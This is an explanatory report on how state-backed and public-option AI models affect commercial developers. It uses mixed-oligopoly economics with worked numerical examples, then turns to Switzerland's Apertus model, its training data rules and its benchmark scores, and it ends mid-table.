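# State-backed and public-option AI models in competition with commercial developers

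## What public AI models and mixed oligopolies are

A public AI model is one that a government or public institution builds, owns or pays for, usually so that citizens, researchers and officials have an alternative to private companies' products. Several states have such models or are funding them, and campaigners want more. Nearly all of these models enter a market that a few private companies already lead. Economists have studied similar markets in other industries since the 1960s. They call them mixed oligopolies, meaning markets with few sellers in which at least one, usually a state-owned firm, pursues something other than profit. Their work bears on how a public model might affect commercial AI developers. It might make them behave better, take business and resources away from them, speed up the race among them, or have no effect on them.

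### What it takes to build and serve a model

The models in this report are foundation models, large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many uses, from answering tax questions to writing software. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, lists the stages of work on a model as pretraining, post-training and deployment. In pretraining, engineers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well. Post-training uses example answers and rewards for good ones to turn this text predictor into a usable assistant. The developer then deploys the model on servers where people can send it requests. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference.

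Training is a fixed cost that the developer pays before anyone uses the model. Inference takes computing power each time the model is used, so its cost grows with the model's popularity. A ministry that has just released a model has paid for training but not for inference. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) bases its argument on this gap: unlike ordinary software, an AI model needs computing power, further training, hosting and oversight before it benefits the public, and only a few organizations can supply them.

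Computing power, or compute, comes from specialized chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) in large data centers. Nvidia had 90 percent of the GPU market in 2023, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market, where developers rent such chips, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. This brief on competition, from an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, also counts specialized skills among the scarce inputs. A public developer therefore has to get chips and hire people in the same markets as the companies it is supposed to compete with.

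Three American companies make the strongest models on public sale in late 2026: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Companies whose models are among the most capable at a given time are called frontier developers. Anthropic's valuation overtook OpenAI's in May, when a private funding round put it at $965 billion. O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion. OpenAI had last reported in March that it was heading for an $852 billion valuation after raising $122 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

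The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight American and Chinese developers had reached the frontier of price and performance, where no one else offers a better model for the same money, but a developer keeps its place there for only a few months. Prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. Customers' bills may not have fallen, because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, process far more text per task. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic because entry is so expensive. Even so, a public model enters a market where firms already compete on price.

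### Public options, sovereign AI, open weights and national champions

People use "public AI" loosely, and four different things tend to run together under the name.

A public option is a service, such as a municipal swimming pool, that the state provides alongside private ones and that customers can choose whether to use. Whether a service is public depends on who pays for it and who runs it.

A country has sovereign AI to the extent that it can build or run AI without foreign suppliers. A privately owned domestic company can help with that as well as a ministry can. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides the idea into four pillars: data, compute, models and norms. Hardly any state could provide all four alone. Because Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, even a government that owns its model outright will usually run it on someone else's chips. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026)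 recommends "managed interdependence" as the practical course, in which a country maps its dependencies layer by layer and then diversifies its suppliers and partners.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. If the developer also publishes the training data, code and methods, the model is fully open. Openness describes what outsiders may do with a model, and private companies release open-weight models too.

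Another type is the subsidized private champion, a company that a government supports with money, cheap computing or contracts while its owners keep control and the profits. Sarvam AI in India is close to this type. *Sovereign AI* describes Sarvam's model as India's first sovereign large language model, produced by a state mission that combines public investment in compute with tools from private firms. Such a company may well reduce a country's dependence on foreigners. But the subsidy itself doesn't give the company a public aim, so an economist would treat it as a private firm with lower costs.

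One project can fit several of these categories. If a state university trains a model on a domestic supercomputer and publishes the weights, the model is public, open and largely sovereign. It isn't a full public option until somebody runs it as a service people can use.

### Four ways for a government to take part

Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, compared the public AI efforts of nine governments, including Britain, India, Singapore and China. They define public AI as government efforts to develop any of four layers: chips and the equipment for making them; data centers and cloud services; models and their data; and applications. They exclude regulation. They also exclude open models without government backing, because no government directs them. Other advocates, such as Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir in *Policy 101*, count utility-style regulation of private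 AI companies as public AI.

Sitaraman and Parek identify four approaches among the nine governments. In one, outsourced provision, the state obtains AI from companies. For example, the American pilot of a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and models, depends mostly on donations from firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsourcing is quick, but the government learns little from it, and it may entrench the companies that win the contracts. Outsiders can hardly tell how common plain purchasing is. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments choosing between the two, mentions Australia's twelve-month agreement with OpenAI and notes that governments disclose such purchases less often than the models they build.

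In networked collaboration, the state pays, and universities, research institutes and nonprofits do the work. Examples include Canada's AI institutes and New York's Empire AI, a computing center whose partner universities guide the technical decisions. These networks can pursue research that has no path to profit. To compete with companies for staff and computers, they would need massive scale, and funding that outlasts a change of government.

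China and the United Arab Emirates both show state-corporate fusion. The Chinese state holds stakes in AI firms and has great influence over the leading ones. In the UAE, members of the royal families invest in AI projects and also head government agencies. This fusion lets the state steer development directly, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell public benefit from private gain.

The last category is public options, which the government itself funds and runs. Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure offers computing power to companies as well as public researchers. Among models, Sitaraman and Parek put the Emirates' Falcon and the American research assistant AuroraGPT in this category. The Emirates therefore appear in two categories, which the scheme allows because many countries mix approaches, sometimes within a single layer.

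These forms of state involvement affect competition in very different ways. A government that buys from OpenAI is a customer of a leading firm, and one that gives scientists a supercomputer changes who can do research. Commercial developers gain a new rival only when a ministry, a state-funded university or a state-controlled company offers its own model. Sitaraman and Parek argue, without measuring the effect, that public options bring competition into a concentrated market. They leave open whether Falcon and AuroraGPT can compete with private models in the long run.

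### Mixed oligopoly

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each has some power over the price. Without intervention, the sellers tend to limit output and charge more than it costs to serve one more customer. In a mixed oligopoly, one seller has an aim other than maximizing profit. Capuano and De Feo (2009) list railways, steel and overnight delivery as industries where public monopolies became mixed oligopolies, and national airlines also began to face private competitors in the 1990s.

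In most of the models, the public firm aims to maximize total surplus, meaning consumers' gains plus all firms' profits. Suppose a customer values a service at $10, the firm charges $6, and providing it costs $4. The customer gains $4 and the firm $2, for a total surplus of $6. A price of $8 would shift $2 from the customer to the firm and leave the total unchanged. At $11 the customer would not buy, and the whole $6 would be lost. A firm that maximizes total surplus therefore cares about price chiefly because high prices prevent worthwhile sales. It also counts its rivals' profits as a gain, which no private firm would do.

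Poyago-Theotoky's *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* describes a public firm in two ways: as one in which the state has significant ownership or control, and, for the purposes of theory, as one that maximizes some notion of social welfare. In practice, a firm can meet one definition without meeting the other. A state may own a developer that pursues prestige or revenue, and a private developer's charter may include goals other than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those it affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic still belongs with the private firms, because no state owns or controls it and a duty to balance these interests falls well short of maximizing total surplus, although the definition of a mixed oligopoly,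 read literally, might already fit a market that includes it.

*Game Theoretic Models of Mixed Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1990), the survey from which later writers take their definition, adds that the public and private firms compete on equal terms, using only market instruments. A state that bans foreign models, or requires its schools to use the national one, is no longer relying on its public firm to influence the market by competing in it.

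The idea of a mixed oligopoly goes back to *Government Firms in Oligopoly Industries* (Merrill and Schneider, 1966), which analyzed what happens when a government firm enters an industry of a few private sellers. Merrill and Schneider saw this as a middle course between "complete government ownership and control" and private ownership under regulation and antitrust law. Few economists took up the idea at first. In *Government enterprise*, Harris and Wiens (1980) could find virtually no other analysis of the problem, and they explained more fully why a government might prefer such a firm to the alternatives.

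Harris and Wiens ruled out nationalizing a whole industry as politically or economically unfeasible. Antitrust law works against collusion, they argued, but it cannot forbid each firm from independently holding back output. Direct price regulation could work if the regulator knew the firms' costs. But it usually has to get those figures from the firms, which have reason to distort them, and a wrong price leads to shortages or gluts. A public firm knows its own costs, which tell it something about its rivals' costs if they use similar technology. In Harris and Wiens's scheme, the public firm announces a target for the industry's output and promises to produce whatever the private firms don't, so they gain nothing by holding back.

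The point about information applies well to AI, because a government that has trained and served a model has some idea of a fair price for inference. Sitaraman and Parek likewise expect public development to make regulators more competent. But the promise to make up the shortfall is a poor fit for AI, because the government would need enough capacity to keep it.

### A comparison of scale

Anthropic (2026) raised about $91.6 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and another $26.0 billion in a simultaneous private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. (Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives $81 billion, the size of the offering before the underwriters exercised their option to buy extra shares.) The total of $117.6 billion is roughly a hundred times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, which *Sovereign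 AI* puts at about $1.14 billion and which has to cover a national computing program as well as models. Even $117.6 billion won't pay for everything Anthropic has planned, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion.

The ratio overstates the handicap in one respect. Anthropic needs much of its compute to serve customers, whereas a public developer that publishes its weights can leave inference to whoever downloads them. According to the OECD, open models have already put pressure on incumbents' prices. But when a public developer leaves inference to others, the companies that host its model are the ones competing with incumbents, and the developer doesn't control the price or quality of what they sell.

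### The possible effects and their signs

| Effect | Meaning | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Private firms lower prices, raise quality or improve their conduct because a public rival exists | A developer changes its prices or terms where the public model competes, soon after it arrives, and by more than it does elsewhere |
| Crowding out | Private output, investment, staff or computing power shrinks because a public rival exists | A private developer loses contracts, engineers, chips or investors to the public project |
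| Additional racer | The entrant leads rivals to develop faster or spend less on safety | Rivals bring releases forward or shorten testing in response to the public project |
| No effect | Commercial developers act as they would have done anyway | Few people use the public model, and developers' prices and plans stay on course |

A public model's effects can differ from place to place, so OpenAI may not notice a model that ruins a start-up in the model's own country.

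It is hard to show that public models push commercial developers to cut prices or improve service. Prices have fallen by nearly 80 percent in 27 months, so a price cut that follows a public launch would probably have happened anyway. Better evidence would be a commercial developer improving its service in one small language just after a public model in that language appeared, while doing nothing for comparable languages.

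Crowding out is worrying when a public firm wins customers because it can afford losses, whereas losing customers to a better rival is ordinary competition. *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises* finds that an enterprise with less interest in profit may have stronger incentives than a private one to price below marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, and to raise its rivals' costs. A public chatbot that charges less than its inference costs would be an example of such pricing, though a government might have good reasons for offering it.

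Companies' public statements are weak evidence of racing, because a company that wants subsidies or lighter rules can point to a foreign state's project whether or not it has changed its own plans. A changed release date is stronger evidence.

A public model may affect the commercial market even when there is a wide capability gap, meaning that it performs much worse than the best commercial models. It may still be good enough for a ministry to threaten to switch to it when a supplier's contract comes up for renewal. The effect would then show in the terms of the new contract, which the public may never see.

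## What happens when a public firm enters a market

Economists usually analyze a public firm's entry with a quantity-setting model known as Cournot competition. All the firms decide at the same time how much to produce, and the price settles where customers will buy that total. In AI, a firm's quantity is roughly the amount of inference its computers can serve. The model is a reasonable starting point because companies order chips and data centers long before they know what customers will pay, even though developers also publish prices. It covers discipline and crowding out, but it doesn't include release dates or safety tests, so racing needs separate models of speed and safety.

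### How private and public firms choose their output

Suppose customers buy Q units of inference in total when the price is P = 100 − Q dollars. They buy 40 units at $60 and 60 units at $40. Producing q units costs a firm q²/2 dollars, so its marginal cost is q dollars. The tenth unit costs about $10 and the thirtieth about $30. Costs would rise like this if a developer had to switch on older, less efficient chips as it produced more.

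A private firm's profit is its revenue minus its cost:

π = (100 − Q)q − q²/2

One more unit brings in P. But it also pushes the market price down by a dollar, so the firm loses a dollar on each of the q units it was selling anyway, and the new unit costs q to make. The firm therefore expands until

P − q − q = 0, or q = P/2

and stops while the price is still twice its marginal cost. This is the holding back of output that a public firm is supposed to cure.

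The public firm maximizes total surplus, which is what customers' purchases are worth to them minus what all the firms spend on production:

W = (100Q − Q²/2) − (the sum of every firm's q²/2)

Call the public firm's output q₀. One more public unit is worth P to the customer who buys it and costs q₀ to make. It lowers the price on everyone's other sales too, but that only moves money from firms to customers, so the public firm ignores it. It expands until

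P − q₀ = 0, or q₀ = P

The public firm keeps producing until another unit would cost more than anyone thinks it is worth. If it stopped earlier, some customer would go without a unit worth more than its cost. At any given price, the public firm sells twice as much as a private firm with the same costs.

### A worked example

With only two private firms in the market, each sells P/2 units, so total output is P, and P = 100 − P gives a price of $50. If a public firm enters, it sells P units, so total output is 2P and the price falls to $33.3. If a third private firm enters instead, total output is 1.5P and the price is $40.

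| | Two private firms | Two private firms and a public entrant | Three private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 | 33.3 | 40 |
| Output of each private firm | 25 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Output of the public firm | – | 33.3 | – |
| Customers' gains | 1,250 | 2,222 | 1,800 |
| Private firms' profits, combined | 1,875 | 833 | 1,800 |
| Public firm's profit | – | 556 | – |
| Total surplus | 3,125 | 3,611 | 3,600 |

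When the public firm enters, the price and each private firm's output both fall by a third. In this model, a private firm always sells half as many units as the price in dollars, so the public firm can't discipline prices without crowding out private output. The private firms still charge twice their marginal cost.

Total surplus rises by 486 with the public entrant and by 475 with the private one, so nearly 98 percent of the gain comes from having one more firm, whoever owns it. Ownership matters much more for how the surplus is divided: customers gain 972 from the public entrant and only 550 from the private one. The public entrant lowers the price to $33.3, the same price as with four private firms, so its effect on price equals that of two private entrants.

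These figures leave out the cost of training a model, and including it considerably weakens the case for public entry. The third private firm earns $600 before training costs. If training costs less than that, a company should already have entered. If it costs more, the public entrant adds $486 of surplus but spends more than $600 on training, which leaves society worse off. If public and private entrants face the same costs, public entry therefore benefits society only where something other than the price of training keeps private firms out, such as the incumbents' control of chips or data. A government could avoid paying to train another model by taking over one of the two existing firms, which would raise total surplus from $3,125 to $3,200.

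### When a profit-maximizing firm does better

*Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989) showed that when a public firm competes with enough private firms, total surplus is lower if it tries to maximize that surplus than if it maximizes profit. In the paper's model, producing q units costs f + kq²/2, where f is a fixed cost and k sets how steeply marginal cost rises. The example here uses k = 1 and leaves out f, which is the same in both columns below.

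| Private rivals | Total surplus with a public firm | Total surplus with a profit-maximizing firm in its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 3,611 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3,878 | 3,889 |
| 4 | 4,063 | 4,082 |

With three private rivals, the public firm makes 28.6 units and each rival makes 14.3. The public firm's last unit costs $28.60 to make, and any rival could have made one more for about half that. If the public firm starts maximizing profit, each of the four firms makes 16.7 units. Total output falls by 4.8 units, which customers valued at $147, but the industry's production costs fall by $159 because production is split evenly, for a net gain of $11. With two private rivals, the same switch causes a net loss of $11, because competition is weaker and the lost output is worth more than the costs saved.

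De Fraja and Delbono's 1986 working paper, *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist*, called the result "rather paradoxical", but the effect is small. In the example, the two regimes differ by less than half a percent, and customers are still better off with the public firm because they pay $28.6 instead of $33.3. The reversal also takes more rivals when marginal cost rises more slowly. If it rises only a tenth as fast, the public firm still does better against three rivals but does worse against four.

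The reversal also depends on all the firms choosing at once. De Fraja and Delbono also studied a public firm that commits to its output before the private firms choose theirs, and government control of the whole industry. With three private rivals, the best commitment is 21.9 units, which gives a total surplus of 3,906, more than either version in the table. Running all four firms as one public service gives 4,000, the most these costs allow, if nationalization does not reduce efficiency. As Poyago-Theotoky notes, there is a clear case against privatizing a public firm that moves first. In AI, moving first would mean funding public computing capacity before the companies plan theirs, and they have already ordered a great deal.

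A government can get the same 3,906 without moving first by changing the firm's objective. A public firm that gives four-sevenths weight to total surplus and three-sevenths to its own profit would choose those 21.9 units. Poyago-Theotoky reports more generally that when the number of firms is fixed, telling a public firm to maximize only welfare is never best. Yi and Wei (2024), in *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets*, cite a similar finding by Cai and colleagues, that a planner who wants to maximize welfare shouldn't adopt welfare as its objective. A public AI developer with a revenue target may therefore serve the public better than one told to expand until price equals cost.

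Governments could also subsidize output instead of changing who owns firms. If three firms each receive $25 for every unit they sell, each produces 25 units, the price falls to $25, and total surplus reaches 3,750, compared with 3,611 with an unsubsidized public firm. The result is the same whether or not one of the three is public, which economists call the privatization neutrality theorem. According to Poyago-Theotoky, the theorem fails when public and private firms have different costs or when some competitors are foreign, and both conditions are likely in AI. International bodies such as the World Trade Organization also disapprove of output subsidies. Still, anyone who advocates a public model to lower prices has to explain why the same money wouldn't achieve more as a subsidy.

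### A public firm with a weaker model

So far we have assumed that the public firm's AI model is as good as its rivals'. If it is less capable, we can represent the gap as a handicap, h, which is the extra cost of getting a result from it as good as a commercial model's. That money might go toward repeated attempts or staff who check the answers. The arithmetic is the same if customers accept the weaker answer but would pay h dollars less for it.

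The public firm's marginal cost is now q₀ + h, so it sells q₀ = P − h. With two private rivals, total output is 2P − h, and the price is

P = (100 + h)/3

| Handicap h | Price | Output of the public firm | Output of each private firm | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 3,611 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 3,200 |
| 40 | 46.7 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 3,078 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 3,125 |

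As the handicap h grows, discipline and crowding out shrink together. Both reach zero at h = 50, where the public firm sells nothing and the market is the same as it was before the firm existed.

Total surplus, however, falls below its starting level of 3,125 once h passes about 27, and stays below it until the public firm drops out at 50. Throughout that range, customers still benefit from lower prices. At h = 40, the public firm makes 6.7 units at more than $40 each, while the private firms cut back by 3.3 units that cost them less than $25 each, so half of the public output replaces cheaper private output. A mediocre but usable public model can therefore do more damage than one bad enough to drop out of the market, and an official who looked only at falling prices would count the mediocre one a success.

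The more private firms there are, the smaller a public firm's handicap must be for it to sell anything. With n private firms, the price before entry is 200/(n + 2), and a public firm with a handicap larger than that sells nothing. The threshold is 50 with two private firms, 40 with three, and 20 with eight, which is the number of developers that the OECD counted at the frontier of price and performance.

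Even these thresholds are generous, because the first unit costs almost nothing to make in this example. If every unit cost at least $20, the public firm would have to cover that cost as well as its handicap, so it could sell only if the handicap was smaller than the incumbents' margin (their price minus their cost). The handicap will also vary by task. A model that is very bad at writing software may be nearly as good as the best at sorting letters, and it would still have some effect on the market for that task.

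### If costs do not rise

The results above all depend on marginal costs rising with output. Suppose instead that every firm, public or private, can make any number of units at $20 each. Two private firms alone would sell 26.7 units each at $46.7. A public firm would expand until the price fell to $20. A private firm selling at that price would earn no profit, so it would cut its output to push the price up, but the public firm would replace whatever it withdrew. In equilibrium, the private firms produce nothing and the public firm supplies all 80 units.

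The public firm then crowds out its private competitors entirely. It also only breaks even on each sale, so it never recovers the cost of training, and taxpayers pay for every new model. (In the rising-cost example, it earned $556 toward that cost, because its earlier units cost less than the price.) Poyago-Theotoky calls these outcomes "rather unsatisfactory" and explains that economists avoid them by assuming either that costs rise or that the public firm is less efficient. *A Mixed Oligopoly Where Private Firms Survive Welfare Maximisation* calls both assumptions questionable. In its model, private firms stay in business because the measure of welfare also depends on how evenly the gains are distributed.

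When unit costs are constant and the public firm is less efficient, the public firm's unit cost caps the price. Poyago-Theotoky analyzes a duopoly in which the private firm's unit cost is zero and the public firm's is c. If c is $20 and demand is as before, the price settles at $20, the private firm sells 20 units, and the public firm sells 60. Without the public firm, the private firm would sell 50 units at $50. Competition cuts the private firm's profit from $2,500 to $400, but it stays in the market because its costs are lower. The public firm's customers pay what it costs to serve them.

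Which assumption suits AI depends on how inference costs change with usage. Theorists tend to assume a constant cost per unit. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, for example, Tsoy (2026) assumes that a model provider's inference costs grow in proportion to the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) explains why a model with few users costs more per token to serve. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and then do arithmetic with them. It can read the parameters once for a whole batch of requests, so the cost per token falls as the batch grows, until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that size, a larger batch saves nothing, and the provider does best to send further requests to more chips at the same cost per token. In the paper's simplest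 case, a provider with only a tenth of the requests needed to reach that size pays ten times as much per token. Low demand therefore makes a public model more expensive to serve, in addition to any disadvantage it has in quality.

Erdil's flat cost of serving another customer assumes that more chips are available at a given rent, $2 an hour in some of the calculations. If all developers expand at once and chips are scarce, the rent rises, and so does that cost. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them, which would make rising costs the better assumption. By contrast, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden surplus of unsold servers. Flat costs seem right for a provider that can rent more chips at the going rate, and rising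 costs for an industry that is short of them. The market may well alternate between ample supply and shortage.

A public developer that serves its model from one national supercomputer fits neither assumption. Its costs are constant until the machine is full, after which it can't sell more at any price. Yi and Wei model a duopoly of this kind, using electricity as their example. Both firms have the same constant costs, but the public one has limited capacity. In the $20 example with two private firms, adding a public firm that can make only 10 units lowers the price from $46.7 to $43.3 and reduces each private firm's sales by 3.3 units. The private firms survive because the public firm can't replace the output they withhold. Two-thirds of what it sells displaces private sales, and the remaining third adds to total output. A free public service that caps each person's use would be limited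 in the same way.

When costs are flat and every firm makes each unit for the same $20, it doesn't matter which firm makes it, so De Fraja and Delbono's reversal disappears. The public firm's capacity and any handicap it has then limit how useful it is.

### Products that differ

Customers see Claude, ChatGPT and a national model as different products, since one may be better at programming and another at Estonian. Tsoy's demand function includes a number, γ, for how readily customers substitute one firm's product for another's. It ranges from 0, where the products don't compete, to 1, where they are identical. Tsoy applies the function to businesses that build on a single private AI provider, but it also works for a market with a public firm.

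If γ is one-half and costs are the same as in the first example, two private firms charge $57.1 and sell 28.6 units each. After a public firm enters, the private firms charge $46.2 and sell 23.1 units each. Their prices and sales both fall by 19 percent, compared with 33 percent when the products were identical. Discipline and crowding out again weaken together, because fewer customers see the public model as a replacement for the one they use.

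The public firm's objective matters more than before, though. Its entry raises total surplus by 1,090, compared with 1,014 for a third private firm, so its objective now accounts for 7 percent of the gain, up from 2 percent. The reversal also takes more private rivals to appear. A public firm does better than a profit-maximizing one against up to five rivals and falls behind only against six. Each product now has its own market, where a private owner would hold back output, and rivals' products are poorer substitutes for what it withholds.

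Developers set prices as well as quantities. Ghosh and Mitra, as reported by Poyago-Theotoky, compare the two kinds of competition for differentiated products with constant costs. Customers do better under price competition when all firms are private, but they do better under quantity competition when one firm is public, because the public firm then competes more aggressively and pushes prices lower. With a public firm, total surplus is still higher under price competition, since firms gain more in profit than customers lose. A public AI developer that publishes a price list may therefore discipline its rivals less than the quantity-setting examples imply.

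A company can also respond by changing its product. In private markets, firms differentiate their products to avoid competing on price. Kitahara and Matsumura show in *Mixed Duopoly, Product Differentiation and Competition* that with a public rival, greater differences can make price competition fiercer when customers respond strongly to price. The private firm then makes its product more similar to the public one than is best for society. In AI, a company might improve its model's Estonian because the Estonian state had released a model, while speakers of another neglected language still waited for a model that served them well. To Estonians this would look like discipline, but it might still be a poor use of the company's effort.

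In other economic models, firms choose quality, which everyone wants more of but not everyone will pay for. The results for public firms vary. According to Poyago-Theotoky, Grilo (1994) models two equally efficient firms that choose quality and then price, and finds that a public firm can bring about the best possible outcome if every customer buys from one or the other. Ishibashi and Kaneko (2008) conclude that the public firm offers too little quality and the private firm too much. Laine and Ma (2017) find some equilibria in which the public product is better and some in which it is worse. A cheap public AI model that is noticeably less capable than the best commercial ones could therefore be a sensible division of labor, since it would serve people who wouldn't pay for the best anyway. But the public firms in these studies choose their quality, so a public developer that falls behind because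 it couldn't get chips or engineers is closer to the handicap case.

### What counts as welfare

The public firm in the first example counts its private rivals' profits as a benefit. A government might not, especially when the rivals are foreign, as the leading AI companies are for nearly every country outside the United States and China.

Suppose that both private firms in the first example are foreign-owned and the public firm cares only about domestic customers and its own profit. An extra unit of public output lowers the price of the foreign firms' sales. The public firm now counts customers' savings on those sales as a gain, because it no longer subtracts the foreign firms' lost revenue. It therefore expands to 50 units, where its marginal cost is $50, although the price is only $25. Each foreign firm shrinks to 12.5 units. Domestic surplus rises from 1,250 before entry to about 2,813,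 whereas a private domestic entrant would raise it to only 2,400. The public firm keeps its advantage over a private domestic entrant until there are six foreign firms.

So the case for a public model is much stronger for a country that imports its AI than for the world as a whole, because part of the country's gain is profit that American shareholders lose. To achieve that gain, the public firm sells below marginal cost, which a competition authority might well regard as predatory. In this example the firm barely breaks even before paying for training, and against three foreign rivals it would lose $250. The calculation ignores the harm done by the taxes that would cover such losses.

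Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, ask how a firm's idea of welfare should affect the price of AI that can do people's jobs. Their firm is a monopolist, so this isn't a mixed oligopoly, and it values its own profit along with other aims. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and the paper has in mind companies that profess a social mission. But its formula applies to any developer with mixed motives, including a state-owned one:

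(P − MC)/P = M/ε

Here MC is marginal cost and ε measures how strongly demand responds to price. M summarizes what the firm cares about. For a pure profit maximizer, M is 1, which gives the textbook monopoly price. Caring about total surplus lowers M toward 0, where price equals marginal cost. Caring about workers who would lose income raises M, possibly above 1.

Lehr and Restrepo then quantify this for 525 American occupations, assuming that AI can do the work of each at half the cost of a person and that 4 percent of affected workers move to other work each year. When the AI first arrives, a profit maximizer charges 32 percent above marginal cost. A "utilitarian" firm, willing to give up $1 of profit for $2 of benefit to the economy, charges about 15 percent. A "conservative" firm, which balances profit against the disruption of labor markets, charges more than the profit maximizer, especially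 for AI that replaces low-paid workers. Its concern about disruption fades as workers find other jobs. In the long run, it charges the same markup as the profit maximizer, which has risen to 50 percent because AI faces less competition from human labor.

Adding concern for the poor to the utilitarian firm's aims changes its markup only slightly. The markup rises by 0.1 percentage points for AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and falls by about one point for AI that replaces the highest-paid. Low-wage workers, whom cheap AI might hurt, don't all come from poor households. The average American cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households earn no wages.

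Lehr and Restrepo also consider a social planner who controls the supply of AI but has no separate stake in profits. This planner is closer to the public firm in the mixed-oligopoly models. Even if the planner cares as much about labor disruption as about welfare, the initial markup is only 7 percent for AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and less than 1 percent for AI that replaces the highest-paid.

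Competition changes that balance. In an extension of the model with several identical AI firms, rivalry already pushes prices toward marginal cost, so a socially minded firm has little left to gain by expanding access. Its concern for workers is just as strong, and becomes its main reason to depart from ordinary pricing, in this case by charging more. The falling prices reported by the OECD suggest that the AI market has already moved some way toward this kind of competition. Lehr and Restrepo's analysis excludes catastrophic risks, which could be a further reason for restraint.

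In the quantity-setting example, a public firm that counts $20 of harm to workers for each unit it produces behaves exactly like one with a handicap of 20. It sells 20 units instead of 33.3, and the price is $40. If it puts the harm at $50, it sells nothing, however good its model is. A finance ministry that wants cheap AI and a labor ministry that wants time for workers to adjust would therefore give the same public developer opposite instructions, and commercial developers would face competitive pressure only if it followed the finance ministry's.

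## Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland's public developers give their model away and leave most of the selling to private companies, unlike the public firm in those models, which sells what it makes. Two federal technical universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus (Latin for "open") with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, CSCS. They released it in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026. There is now more than a year of evidence about who wants such a model.

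### How the universities built it

Apertus is the flagship of the Swiss AI Initiative, a research program led by EPFL and ETH Zurich. According to EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, the funding came from CSCS, the board that governs the two universities, and partners, chiefly Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company. CSCS provided more than 10 million GPU hours on its Alps supercomputer, and those hours also had to cover research on models for particular fields. Renting that much GPU time at $2 an hour would cost about $20 million. Anthropic raised nearly 6,000 times that amount in November 2026.

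Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text, using up to 4,096 GPUs at once. The text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of it is not in English. Post-training covers 149 languages, but Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) caution in *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report on the new version, that most of the instruction-following and reasoning examples come from a few dozen languages. They have not tested how well the model performs in the many others.

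The team's rules on data are unusually strict. Website owners can ask AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away by listing them in a robots.txt file. Many owners did so only after crawlers had already copied their pages. The Swiss team checked which owners had opted out as of January 2025 and removed their pages even from data collected earlier. It also filtered out personal data and toxic text. To keep the model from reproducing its training text, the team used a training method called the Goldfish objective, which skips some tokens so that the model never learns a whole passage word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this strongly suppressed verbatim reproduction, even of texts repeated 128 times in training.

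For version 1.5, the team continued training the existing models, using 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one. Apertus can now process images as well as text. It can also process speech, but this feature is experimental, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) by Public AI, which runs a service that offers the model to people outside Switzerland. Apertus can consider up to 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. An optional thinking mode lets it work through a problem before answering, which raised the small model's score on a set of competition math problems from 51 to 71 percent. But the model can't yet think and use tools, such as a search engine, in the same request, and the team did not design this version for agents.

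### How far behind it is

Xu and colleagues compared the large model with other open models, all with thinking mode off. The table gives some of the scores, in percent. OLMo is a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. Llama and Gemma are open-weight models from Meta and Google.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
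|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

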